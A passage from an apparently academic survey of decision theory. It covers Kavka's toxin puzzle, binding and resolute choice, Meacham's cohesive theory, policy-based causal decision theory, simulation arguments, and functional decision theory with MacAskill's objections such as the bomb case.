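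Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests this idea without a predictor of acts. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, the billionaire pays her in the morning, and she is free to change her mind after that. But by the afternoon, drinking can only hurt her. Kavka concluded that a rational person would foresee that she won't drink, and so couldn't form the intention.

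Gauthier thought she should form the intention and drink. In his view, an act is rational if it makes her life go as well as possible among the acts that fit her commitments. Suppose the money has a utility of 100 and the illness −10. Someone who intends to drink and does so gets 90, while someone who can't form the intention gets nothing. She would get 100 by intending to drink and then refusing, but she can't sincerely plan to do that. Like a one-boxer, she gives up a small benefit at the end because only people who would give it up receive the large one.

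This is a good argument for being a person who would drink. But by the afternoon, she already has the money or doesn't, and drinking won't change that. Gauthier has to say that her commitment still gives her a reason to drink, even though she would lose nothing by breaking it. A critic can accept that the disposition to drink is valuable and still regard drinking as a drawback of having it.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, object to any requirement of rationality that applies only to a sequence of choices. They argue that people make particular decisions at particular times, and that if each decision is rational, there is nothing left to criticise. A defender of resolute choice could reply that someone who has settled on a plan doesn't face a new decision at every step. But that person still needs a reason to continue with the plan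 unless she can't reconsider it, in which case she has bound herself.

Resolute choice also offers little help to someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are in front of her, because she has no earlier plan to keep. To give her a reason to take one box, we need the stronger principle that people should act as they *would* have planned to act.

Barnett discusses a counterexample to this kind of principle, based on a suggestion by Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to me. I get a $100 discount if I registered my interest last year, but I can't remember whether I did. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. If I forgot to register, joining would lose me $50. If p is the probability that I registered, joining has an expected value of $50p − $50(1 − p), or $100p − $50. I should join only if p is at least one half, however good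 the plan was.

The example means that a theory based on hypothetical plans has to allow that the agent may not have carried out the earlier steps. It doesn't refute Gauthier or McClennen, who write about plans that people have actually made.

### The inability to bind oneself as an excuse

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that a rational person may foresee a disaster and still make the choices that lead to it. In their main example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another. In Christopher Meacham's version, the pieces have utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If Eve takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, and the expulsion has a utility of −10. She believes that her decision about one piece neither influences her decisions about the others nor is evidence about them.

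Taking the first piece is then better whatever else she does. If she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing it won't save her, and if she isn't, taking it is harmless. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had nearly 1 by stopping after a large number of pieces. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help her, because she will then have the same reason to take one more.

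If Eve could bind herself to stop, she would. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people in her position may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) turns this into a general rule, the *Binding Principle*, under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. He reports that the three philosophers confirmed that this was their view. Binding here means having extra options that lead straight to the outcome of a plan, rather than having a strong will.

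Meacham shows that, under the principle, several of EDT's losses would not count against it. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT could bind herself, before seeing what was inside, to take only the left box, and would probably find a million dollars there. In Arntzenius's baseball case, she could bind herself, before hearing any announcements, to bet on the Yankees.

CDT would benefit less. In Meacham's example, a predictor makes her forecast before the chooser is born. A follower of CDT would then bind himself to take both boxes and end up just as poor. EDT would therefore keep an argument from riches under the principle, while CDT would lose its usual counterexamples to EDT. Timing also matters in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who could bind himself before the seller made her prediction would decline, since committing to either box loses $0.25 on average. After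 the prediction, he would bind himself to buy.

An agent who follows CDT gains more from binding himself in a case that Meacham takes from Reed Richter. A traveller is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death is waiting in one of them. Each city is an hour away, night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside then. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. He wanders for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight to it.

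But Meacham rejects the principle, because giving people the option to bind themselves changes the problem. A theory's good advice in one problem doesn't excuse its bad advice in another. Knowing everything would also help people, but we don't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who don't know everything.

Wells agrees, and adds that Eva's inability to bind herself can't explain why she does worse than Casey in Newcomb Coin Toss, because Casey has the same inability.

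Wells and Meacham both accept a weaker principle. If no decision theory could avoid a bad result without binding, the result doesn't count against any of them. This seems right, but it excuses few bad results. CDT avoids Eva's loss and EDT avoids the buyer's. Even Eve could follow the rule "take the first hundred pieces and no more". We can write a rule for almost any sequence of acts a person can perform, so the harder task is finding a plausible theory that recommends the right one.

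Eve's case might instead be a reason to doubt that a sure loss shows irrationality. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes people like her as open to endless exploitation even though their preferences have no obvious defect. If binding and other proposed solutions fail, it is harder to argue that such exploitation proves irrationality. However, the buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses his $0.20 after only two decisions, so a critic of CDT could restrict the argument to finite sequences of decisions.

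### Theories that recommend not following themselves

In 1982 Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, to which we can apply the theory. Meacham calls a theory *self-recommending* for a person if it ranks no strategy above following the theory, given that person's beliefs and desires. Meacham sets aside people who expect to forget something, to change their values or to depart from the theory, since relying on their later choices might be a bad strategy for them under any theory.

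Neither EDT nor CDT always passes this test:

- EDT would advise someone who is going to face transparent boxes to follow a theory that takes only the left box. Wells adds that it would advise Eva to follow CDT in Newcomb Coin Toss.
- CDT would advise Eve to follow a rule that stops after some number of pieces. It would also advise Casey to become a one-boxer before the predictor's examination.

If a billionaire paid everyone who gave up EDT, EDT would recommend giving it up, but that wouldn't show that EDT gives bad advice about anything else. The same goes for any other theory that takes account of money. CDT's advice to become a one-boxer and EDT's advice about the transparent boxes are similar, because in both cases the predictor rewards people for how they are disposed to choose.

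Newcomb Coin Toss is more troubling for EDT because a fair coin determines what is in the box. Eva would do better by following CDT, but only because she would make different choices. Wells calls this failure anomalous, since Eva makes only two decisions and expects to stay rational and keep her information and values throughout. Eve's loss also comes from her own choices, but it requires infinitely many of them, and EDT gives her the same advice as CDT.

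### Judging an act by the best policy

Meacham offers a theory that judges acts by asking which policy would have been best from the start. A *comprehensive strategy*, S, assigns an act to every decision problem a person could face, where each problem includes her beliefs and desires at the time. Let w range over the ways the world could be, and let P₀ and u₀ be the probabilities and utilities she started with. The value of a strategy is:

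C(S) = Σ P₀(w, supposing S) × u₀(w)

She should find the strategy with the highest C and do whatever it assigns to her present situation. Meacham calls this *cohesive* decision theory. The theory is evidential if "supposing S" means conditional probability, and causal if it means causal probability. Unlike resolute choice, it doesn't require her to have made a plan or to have unusual willpower.

The evidential version does well in the cases where EDT did badly. In Newcomb Coin Toss, an agent who follows it neither pays the fee nor buys the box. In Weatherson's game with a coin and a signal, it recommends always saying "Up", which has the higher average payoff. If the 400 prize were only 40, it would recommend "Down" after tails, so the size of the prize affects its recommendation even when the player can no longer win it.

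The drawback is that people sometimes have to act for the sake of prizes they know they can't win. In the transparent boxes case, if someone's strategy is to take only the left box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, either prediction about her would come true, and Meacham supposes that a stingy predictor would leave the left box empty. The best strategy is therefore to take only the left box whatever one sees. Someone who follows it and finds the left box empty has to leave with nothing, although she can see $1,000 in the other box.

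Meacham acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and gives another example. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so she should go according to cohesive theory, even though she will probably drink once she is there.

Many people have also asked Meacham why an agent should rely on her initial probabilities when she now knows more. He answers that her strategy responds to what she has learned, because it can assign different acts to people with different evidence. The objection begs the question if the critic assumes that a reasonable act is one that maximises expected utility by the agent's current probabilities. Meacham thinks we should accept a theory to the extent that it gives the intuitively right advice.

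That is a fair reply to someone who merely restates the standard theory. But it makes the case for cohesive theory depend on intuitions about examples, and the theory's advice to someone looking at an empty box is hard to accept on the basis of intuition. There is also a question about which probabilities count as initial. A person's actual first opinions seem arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the probabilities a person ought to have if they had no evidence. Their choice now would then depend on what would have been worth planning before they knew anything about their life.

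Barnett develops a causal theory of this kind, partly with artificial agents in mind, since they are more likely than people to meet copies of themselves. *Policy-based causal decision theory* distinguishes a person's act from the policy that produces it. In Newcomb's problem, Barnett draws causal arrows from the policy to both the act and the prediction. We work out what would follow from changing the policy, and since the change affects both, one-boxing is better. In the smoking lesion case, the policy does not influence the lesion, so the theory recommends smoking, as CDT does.

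Barnett doesn't defend one-boxing by pointing to the riches of one-boxers, and agrees with Joyce that this argument takes the wrong point of view. The thought is instead that someone who chooses one box also chooses to have been the kind of person who takes one box. Barnett answers three objections to this idea:

- People can choose acts but not policies. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of acts assigned to problems, so anyone who is free to choose the acts is free to choose the policy.
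- It changes the problem to imagine having had a different policy. Barnett replies that the theory still recommends an act in the original problem, and only evaluates it in a new way.
- The theory would endorse acting as if one had made every sensible preparation, as in the gym case. Barnett claims that a careful formal version agrees with CDT there and makes joining depend on the probability that one registered.

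The reply to the first objection seems too quick. Choosing an act now may settle my policy for this problem from now on, but that doesn't mean I can settle what it was last week, when the predictor examined me. If my policy was already fixed then, my present choice reveals it but doesn't cause it. This is close to Wolfgang Spohn's view that the decision comes before the prediction, and it faces the same difficulty about people who can still change their minds.

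Prediction from DNA is also a problem for the theory. If a person's genes influence both her policy and the prediction, changing her policy would not change the prediction, just as it does not change the lesion. On the usual reading of such causal diagrams, the theory should then recommend taking two boxes. Its advice would therefore depend on whether the predictor studied the chooser's way of thinking or something that helped to produce it.

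### Decision theories as the variable in an experiment

Greene also defends policies by comparing decision theory to testing medicines. A pharmacist varies the treatment, holds other factors fixed and observes who recovers. Decision theorists can do the same in thought experiments, but they have to choose what to vary. Greene thinks that disagreements about Newcomb's problem are often about what to vary, not about the definition of expected utility.

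| What the experiment varies | What it holds fixed | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Whatever the act doesn't affect, including the prediction | Take both | Take both |
| Acts | Only what the act is no evidence about | Take one | Take both |
| Decision theories | Whatever following the theory doesn't affect | Take one | Take one |

The first row corresponds to CDT and the second to EDT. Greene favours the third, under which a decision theory is good if its followers succeed because they follow it. EDT's followers do well when one box is opaque, but Greene denies that this vindicates EDT, because they do badly when both boxes are transparent.

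Greene draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name "heads" or "tails" without communicating, with a prize if they matched. Standard game theory treats the two answers alike and suggests choosing at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better. Schelling inferred that a rule that succeeds in such games is rational, even if nobody can derive it from first principles.

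One objection is that rationality depends on what people believe, while an experiment measures what happens to them. To address this, Greene describes the person's beliefs in full, constructs a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out how well each theory would do there. A person therefore doesn't count as irrational merely because her evidence was misleading.

This makes the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument more precise, but it gives no reason to vary theories instead of acts. Someone in front of two boxes is deciding what to take, so a two-boxer can say that the relevant experiment varies the act. She can also accept Greene's result as an answer to which theory people should be taught before they meet the predictor.

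The experiment becomes harder to interpret when the prediction relies on DNA. If we assigned theories to adults at random, their theories would be unrelated to their genes, so both groups would find the million equally often and the two-boxers would end up $1,000 richer on average. Greene avoids this by stipulating that the predictor is accurate about each type of person. But then the one-boxers' success may come from whatever made them one-boxers, a possibility that a controlled experiment is supposed to rule out.

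### Choosing as a possible simulation

A follower of CDT might reach the best policy without judging policies at all if he thinks that he could be the predictor's simulation, as Neal suggested in the case of a nearly perfect predictor. Suppose that Casey thinks this is 50% likely, and that a simulated Casey would care about the money the real one gets. If Casey is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real opaque box. If not, it costs $1,000. As Cooper and colleagues calculate, one-boxing is then better by:

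0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A much smaller chance would be enough. One-boxing has the higher U whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect either. Cooper and colleagues describe one who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, she simulates the chooser and does what the simulation indicates. She is right 75% of the time, so the best policy in advance is to take one box, which averages $750,000, compared with $251,000 for taking both.

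Philosophers disagree about what probability Casey should assign to being the simulated one. One method keeps the coin at 50% and divides the tails half equally between the real Casey and the simulated one, which gives 25%. The other treats the three possible positions as equally likely, which gives one third. CDT recommends taking one box on either method, with an expected advantage of $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

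Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. They represent the way other people or predictors depend on the chooser by a function. It takes the probability with which the chooser performs each act and gives the probabilities of what the others do. Their example involves two sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoners' dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability:

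F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can get the same probabilities by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each occasion. Theodora then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so on the counting method she gives herself a 1 in 7 chance of being real.

Dorothea gets 3 if both sisters cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Her average payoff is therefore 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p). This is about 2.08 if she always or never cooperates, but about 2.19 if she cooperates roughly 88% of the time. CDT permits that policy if she has these beliefs about who she might be.

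The general results depend on the shape of the function:

- If it is a polynomial of a suitable kind, simulations can reproduce it exactly, and CDT permits every policy that is best in advance.
- If it is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some sequence of policies that CDT permits in the approximations approaches the best ones.
- If it is differentiable, which roughly means that it has no jumps or sharp corners, there is a way to assign these beliefs without approximation, and CDT again permits every policy that is best in advance.

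"Best in advance" is meant evidentially here, so it counts everything correlated with the policy, whether or not the policy causes it. CDT may also permit other, worse policies. The approach can fail if the function has jumps, or if the others' actions at different times are not independent given their policies. Cooper and colleagues also assume that the chooser can randomise.

If Casey might be a simulation, Casey's choice might cause the predictor to fill the box, which removes the conflict without changing CDT. This is much less plausible if the predictor never simulates anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a chooser might still identify with the prediction, because anything that behaves exactly as she does should count as a copy of her. But a predictor who looks up DNA in a statistical table doesn't produce anything that deliberates. Casey is deliberating, which seems to be good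 evidence that Casey is the real chooser, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes.

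## Functional decision theory and subjunctive dependence

A chooser who thinks she might be the predictor's simulation can take one box for ordinary causal reasons. Functional decision theory (FDT) offers a reason that applies even if she is sure she is the real chooser. According to FDT, the predictor worked out what her decision procedure would output, and she is now working out the same thing, so she should choose as if she were settling the result of both calculations.

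In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a rival to both CDT and EDT. It developed from *timeless decision theory*, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. MIRI, their research institute, summarises FDT's rule in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) as choosing the output of one's decision algorithm that would lead to the best results if every copy of the algorithm gave it. FDT rejects two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, though not because two-boxing has the lower V, and in other problems FDT itself recommends policies that do not maximise V.

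### Two meanings of "subjunctive"

Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT uses subjunctive conditionals, such as "if I were to take one box, I would get nothing". Causal decision theorists read these conditionals strictly. Schwarz explains in a blog post that Howard Sobel used a special conditional, which is true if the result already holds and would still hold if the agent acted, or if it doesn't hold yet but the act would cause it. On this reading, an empty opaque box would still be empty if the chooser took only that box.

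FDT is based on a different relation, *subjunctive dependence*. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336. Neither affects the other, and their designs may differ, but they agree because they compute the same function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence. Had the owner of one bought a green calculator, the other would still be pink.

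Yudkowsky and Soares give no strict definition, so Barnett suggests one. On this definition, B subjunctively depends on A if any of these conditions holds:

- A and B are physical events, and B causally depends on A.
- A is the claim that the agent's decision function gives a certain output for a certain input, and B follows logically from A.
- A is a claim of that kind, and B is the agent's physical act.

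FDT therefore counts every dependence that CDT does, and some that CDT ignores. It counts fewer than EDT, which also includes correlations unrelated to how the agent decides.

### How FDT evaluates an option

A follower of FDT chooses in four steps:

1. She identifies the function that she is computing. Its input is her beliefs, goals and observations, and its output is an act.
2. For each act open to her, she supposes that the function gives that act as its output for her present input.
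3. She changes everything that depends on the output. This includes her own act, the acts of anyone else who computes the function, the forecasts of anyone who has worked out its output, and the effects of all of these. She leaves everything else as it is.
4. She calculates the average utility of each act on these suppositions, and takes the act with the highest.

If D is her decision function, x is what she has observed, and o ranges over the possible outcomes, she maximises:

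**Functional expected utility:** F(a) = Σ P(o, supposing that D(x) = a) × u(o)

CDT and FDT work in much the same way, but CDT starts from the physical act, so the prediction does not change. FDT starts from the output of the function, on which both the act and the prediction depend.

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time because she has an accurate model of how the chooser decides. Then:

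F(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

F(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

V has the same values here, but it can change as the chooser learns about herself. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, as she becomes surer of her choice, it becomes weaker evidence about what is in the box. F doesn't change in this way. A follower of FDT may be almost certain that she will take one box and that it holds the million. She still leaves the $1,000, because supposing that she takes both boxes means supposing that her function has a different output, and a predictor who modelled the function would then have left the box empty. So even if the tickle defence shows that EDT recommends taking both boxes, it doesn't show that FDT does.

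In his work on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky argued that a predictor differs from a gene or lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. A follower of CDT would bind herself in advance to take one box, but not to give up smoking, because quitting wouldn't reduce her risk of cancer. FDT keeps this distinction at the time of choice, so it recommends both one-boxing and smoking.

### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

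In a problem from Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 when they arrive. He can't enforce the promise, but he is 99% accurate at telling whether she will keep it. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, CDT and EDT both tell her to keep her money. Paying can't help to rescue her, and she doesn't need any more evidence that she is safe. But if she can foresee that she will reason like this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her to die. FDT considers what the driver would have detected if her decision function had given each answer:

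F(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

F(refuse) = 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

FDT therefore tells her to pay, even though she is already safe.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In the form that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if she expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. The chooser sees the million. CDT and EDT tell her to take everything, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. FDT tells her to leave the $1,000:

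F(one-box on seeing the million) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

F(two-box on seeing the million) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The extra $10 in the first line comes from the rare cases in which the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty and the chooser takes the $1,000. FDT lets her take the money because the forecast concerns only what she would do on seeing a full box. A follower of Meacham's cohesive theory, by contrast, might have to leave with nothing when a stingy predictor leaves the box empty.

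FDT takes account of what the chooser sees, but differently from CDT and EDT. Under CDT and EDT, the chooser uses an observation to rule out possibilities, so one who sees a full box gives no weight to the possibility that it is empty. Under FDT, the chooser uses the observation to identify the input to the function, then considers what would be the case if the function gave a different output for that input. It may be that the chooser would then have seen an empty box.

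Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is odd. They answer that people willing to take both boxes usually find the second one empty, and that many readers who would take both boxes would also pay the driver. But the cases aren't quite alike, because the traveller made a promise to someone who saved her life. We might think she should pay for moral reasons without thinking it irrational to keep the money.

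### Where FDT parts from EDT

Paying the driver is $1,000 worse by V than refusing, and leaving the visible $1,000 is $1,000 worse than taking it, so both are non-evidential policies. FDT departs much further from V in a case called XOR blackmail.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and would pay, or has termites and would not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

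If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, and if she refuses, she can be sure she has them. V is therefore −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, so EDT tells her to pay. CDT and FDT tell her to refuse, because neither her payment nor the output of her decision function affects whether there are termites. The output of her decision function affects only whether the predictor sends the letter.

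Suppose 1% of such houses have termites. Homeowners who would refuse lose $10,000 on average. Those who would pay lose $10,990, because they have termites just as often and also pay $1,000 whenever they have none. Self-knowledge doesn't remove this problem for EDT, since a homeowner who knows exactly how she reasons still learns the same thing from the letter.

An evidentialist could ask why the homeowner should treat the termites as fixed but not the prediction, since both are in the past. According to FDT, the difference is that only the predictor worked out her decision. Barnett agrees that this difference matters but explains it causally, on the ground that the agent's policy influences the prediction.

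FDT also gives stable advice in Death in Damascus. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) argues that unstable problems are good tests of decision theories because people's intuitions agree more about them than about Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares think EDT gets these problems right for the wrong reason, since it also treats spurious correlations as relevant.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which Death is infallible, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. When a follower of FDT supposes that she flees, she also supposes that Death's appointment book lists Aleppo. She will die either way, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

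Now suppose someone offers her a truly random coin for $1, which would give her an even chance of escaping. FDT recommends buying it. A follower of CDT who has deliberated until her beliefs settle gives staying a probability of 50.05%. Both cities then have a U of $499,500, as does using the coin to choose, so she won't pay $1 for it. She knows she will die without the coin, but the CDT calculation already gives her about an even chance of surviving. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gets such a case wrong.

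| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | Is FDT's choice non-evidential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | No |
| Prisoners' dilemma with an exact twin | Confess | Stay silent | Stay silent | No |
| Death in Damascus | Unstable | Stay | Stay | No |
| Hitchhiker, once in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Yes, by $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | Yes, by $1,000 |
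| XOR blackmail, after the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Yes, by $999,000 |

A follower of FDT therefore can't accept the premise that following a non-evidential policy is always irrational. She objects to two-boxing because the same procedure would have produced a better result, wherever anyone carried it out, if its output had been to take one box.

If we calculate V for whole policies before the agent observes anything, FDT's choice has the higher V in the last three rows too. But FDT differs from an evidential theory of policies when a policy is correlated with something that doesn't depend on the decision function, such as a gene.

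### Supposing that a function has a different output

A mathematical function has only one output for each input. If D outputs one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, "D outputs two-boxing" is mathematically false, like "6288 + 1048 = 3159". To compare her options, a follower of FDT has to suppose that such a falsehood is true and work out what else would be true.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever they can derive from that supposition, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, supposing that D recommends two-boxing would imply that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. Barnett adds that one could then use FDT to recommend any act by deriving an arbitrarily high utility for it.

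The agent therefore has to draw some consequences and not others. Schwarz sees two further difficulties:

- She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while she makes the supposition. But basic arithmetic may entail that the supposition is false, so her revised probabilities would no longer obey the rules of probability.
- It is unclear what else D would recommend. If a different output in this problem would also mean a different output in another, FDT might recommend an act here because of the benefits of some other act there.

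Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to discover subjunctive dependencies, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Their formula needs a diagram of what depends on the function's output, but they don't explain how to construct one. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison helps only in part, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas a follower of FDT may already be almost certain of what her function outputs when she supposes that it outputs something else.

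They also say that she only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction of her act would differ, and that people can often do this. That is reasonable when the predictor has an exact copy of her, but someone who can tell what FDT recommends in easy cases doesn't yet know what it recommends in hard ones.

Schwarz wonders why the agent can't just suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in this problem, a supposition that could have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which she imagines using a different decision function. They object that she would still have to imagine her predictors forecasting as if her actual function behaved like the new one.

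This objection seems too quick when the predictor has examined the chooser, because if the chooser had been different, the predictor would have examined a different sort of person. The objection is stronger when the chooser has a twin on a distant planet who reasons in the same way by coincidence, because changing one twin wouldn't change the other. So in many versions of Newcomb's problem, functional decision theory could replace the impossible supposition with the ordinary one that the chooser had been different, but it would then be close to the policy-based form of CDT.

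The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in June 2026 that nobody could ever properly define such suppositions, according to *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), which defends FDT in reply but leaves this objection to others. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) accepts that FDT may have problems with its definitions and proposes a "pragmatic" version designed to avoid them. It also argues that decision theory turns into game theory when predictors forecast what people would do in situations that never arise.

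### When two processes compute the same function

Even if we knew how to suppose that a function had a different output, we would still need to know who else was computing it. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, but otherwise works like ours. It computes a different function from ours if the sign means the same thing there, but the same function if people there use the sign for positive numbers. MacAskill thinks that which function it computes depends on how we interpret the symbols, and that no further fact settles it. If so, whether a predictor ran the chooser's algorithm would also be arbitrary, and so would FDT's advice.

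He also argues that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve the chooser's algorithm. Perhaps Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the chooser comes from. This looks like mere correlation, so FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes. It would probably recommend the same for Neal's statistical predictor and for a predictor who relies on DNA. FDT and CDT may therefore recommend the same choice in the versions of Newcomb's problem that could most easily happen.

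Abram Demski, who has worked on related theories, suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this result. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the forecast. A follower of FDT should probably reject this claim. She already thinks the right choice differs between cases with a predictor and cases with a gene, so she can't treat every strong correlation as a reason to take one box.

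A defender of FDT has a harder problem in drawing the boundary between a predictor and a mere physical process. Suppose that a brain lesion makes people take one box and also, by some physical process, puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that a person looks for the lesion and fills the box if she finds it. If this makes her a predictor in the relevant sense, FDT recommends taking one box. MacAskill imagines a series of cases between these two, in which the observer understands less and less of what she is doing. Somewhere in the series, a tiny change would have to reverse FDT's advice, and it is hard to see why such a small change should matter.

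*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) answers that once we assume subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor, one-boxing must be right. MacAskill could accept this, because his objection is that we have no way to determine when to make the assumption. In a reply under MacAskill's post, Demski says that similar problems affect other theories, such as EDT when we apply it to computer programs that can prove too much about their own behaviour. This may be true, but we can work out what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem without identifying algorithms.

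### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection doesn't depend on any of these uncertainties and uses a case in which a person has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was "right", so the bomb is in the left box. The person is the last one in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

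CDT and EDT recommend that she pay the $100. FDT recommends the left box, because if her function's output were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken the left box too, and there would be no bomb. If burning to death is as bad as losing C dollars, F is −C/10²⁴ for the left box and −$100 for the right one, so FDT's recommendation holds unless C is more than 10²⁶.

MacAskill thinks this violates a very basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain what each option would bring should take the best one. FDT also violates it in the transparent boxes case, but there the agent gives up $1,000 and still gets $1 million.

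Demski defends taking the left box by asking how people come to be in this situation. He thinks we should judge a policy by its results over all the cases the set-up could produce. Almost everyone who would take the left box finds no bomb and saves $100, and only one in a trillion trillion burns. He argues that *updateless decision theory*, a relative of FDT, makes this standard clearer. It recommends the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities the agent had before observing anything.

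MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities can be a poor guide. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy in advance was to choose whichever she turned out to like, which also leads to hummus. This answer doesn't resolve the bomb case. Someone who sees the bomb can agree that the policy of taking the left box was an excellent gamble and still ask why she should follow it now that doing so will kill her.

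Another commenter under MacAskill's post asks what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, its choice doesn't show what the chooser would do on seeing one, so she can safely take the right box. If it did see a bomb, the chooser might be the simulation. If she is sure she would take the left box, she should then think she is almost certainly the simulation, because real people with that policy hardly ever see a bomb.

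In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog reports hearing a similar reply about Newcomb's problem from many functional decision theorists. In the bomb case, this reply makes taking the left box far less absurd, provided that simulated people don't suffer and that the person choosing cares about the real chooser's $100. But the reply relies on her not knowing whether she is real or simulated, so CDT could use it too, and it doesn't help FDT if she knows that she is real.

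*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) suggests treating such verdicts as cooperation with one's past self rather than as part of decision theory, on the grounds that this makes the same recommendations easier to accept. The proposal does explain why someone might go through with a plan that no longer benefits her. However, the woman facing the bomb has made no promise, and even a real promise to save $100 would hardly oblige her to burn to death.

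Weatherson suspects that the best arguments against theories like FDT involve generally reliable predictors who we know have made a mistake, though he defers those arguments. In the bomb case, for example, a chooser who is sure that she will take the left box knows that the predictor was wrong about her.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a less gruesome case, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer can run a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she expects the victim to pay. Let e be the chance that she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. Then F is −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000e for refusing, so FDT recommends refusing if e is below 0.1% and paying if e is above it.

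FDT therefore allows for fallible predictors, but only through their general error rate. If e is 0.09% and a committed refuser receives the demand, she knows that the predictor has made a mistake. Refusing will now cost her $999,000 more than paying, but under FDT she should still refuse.

### Whether followers of FDT do better

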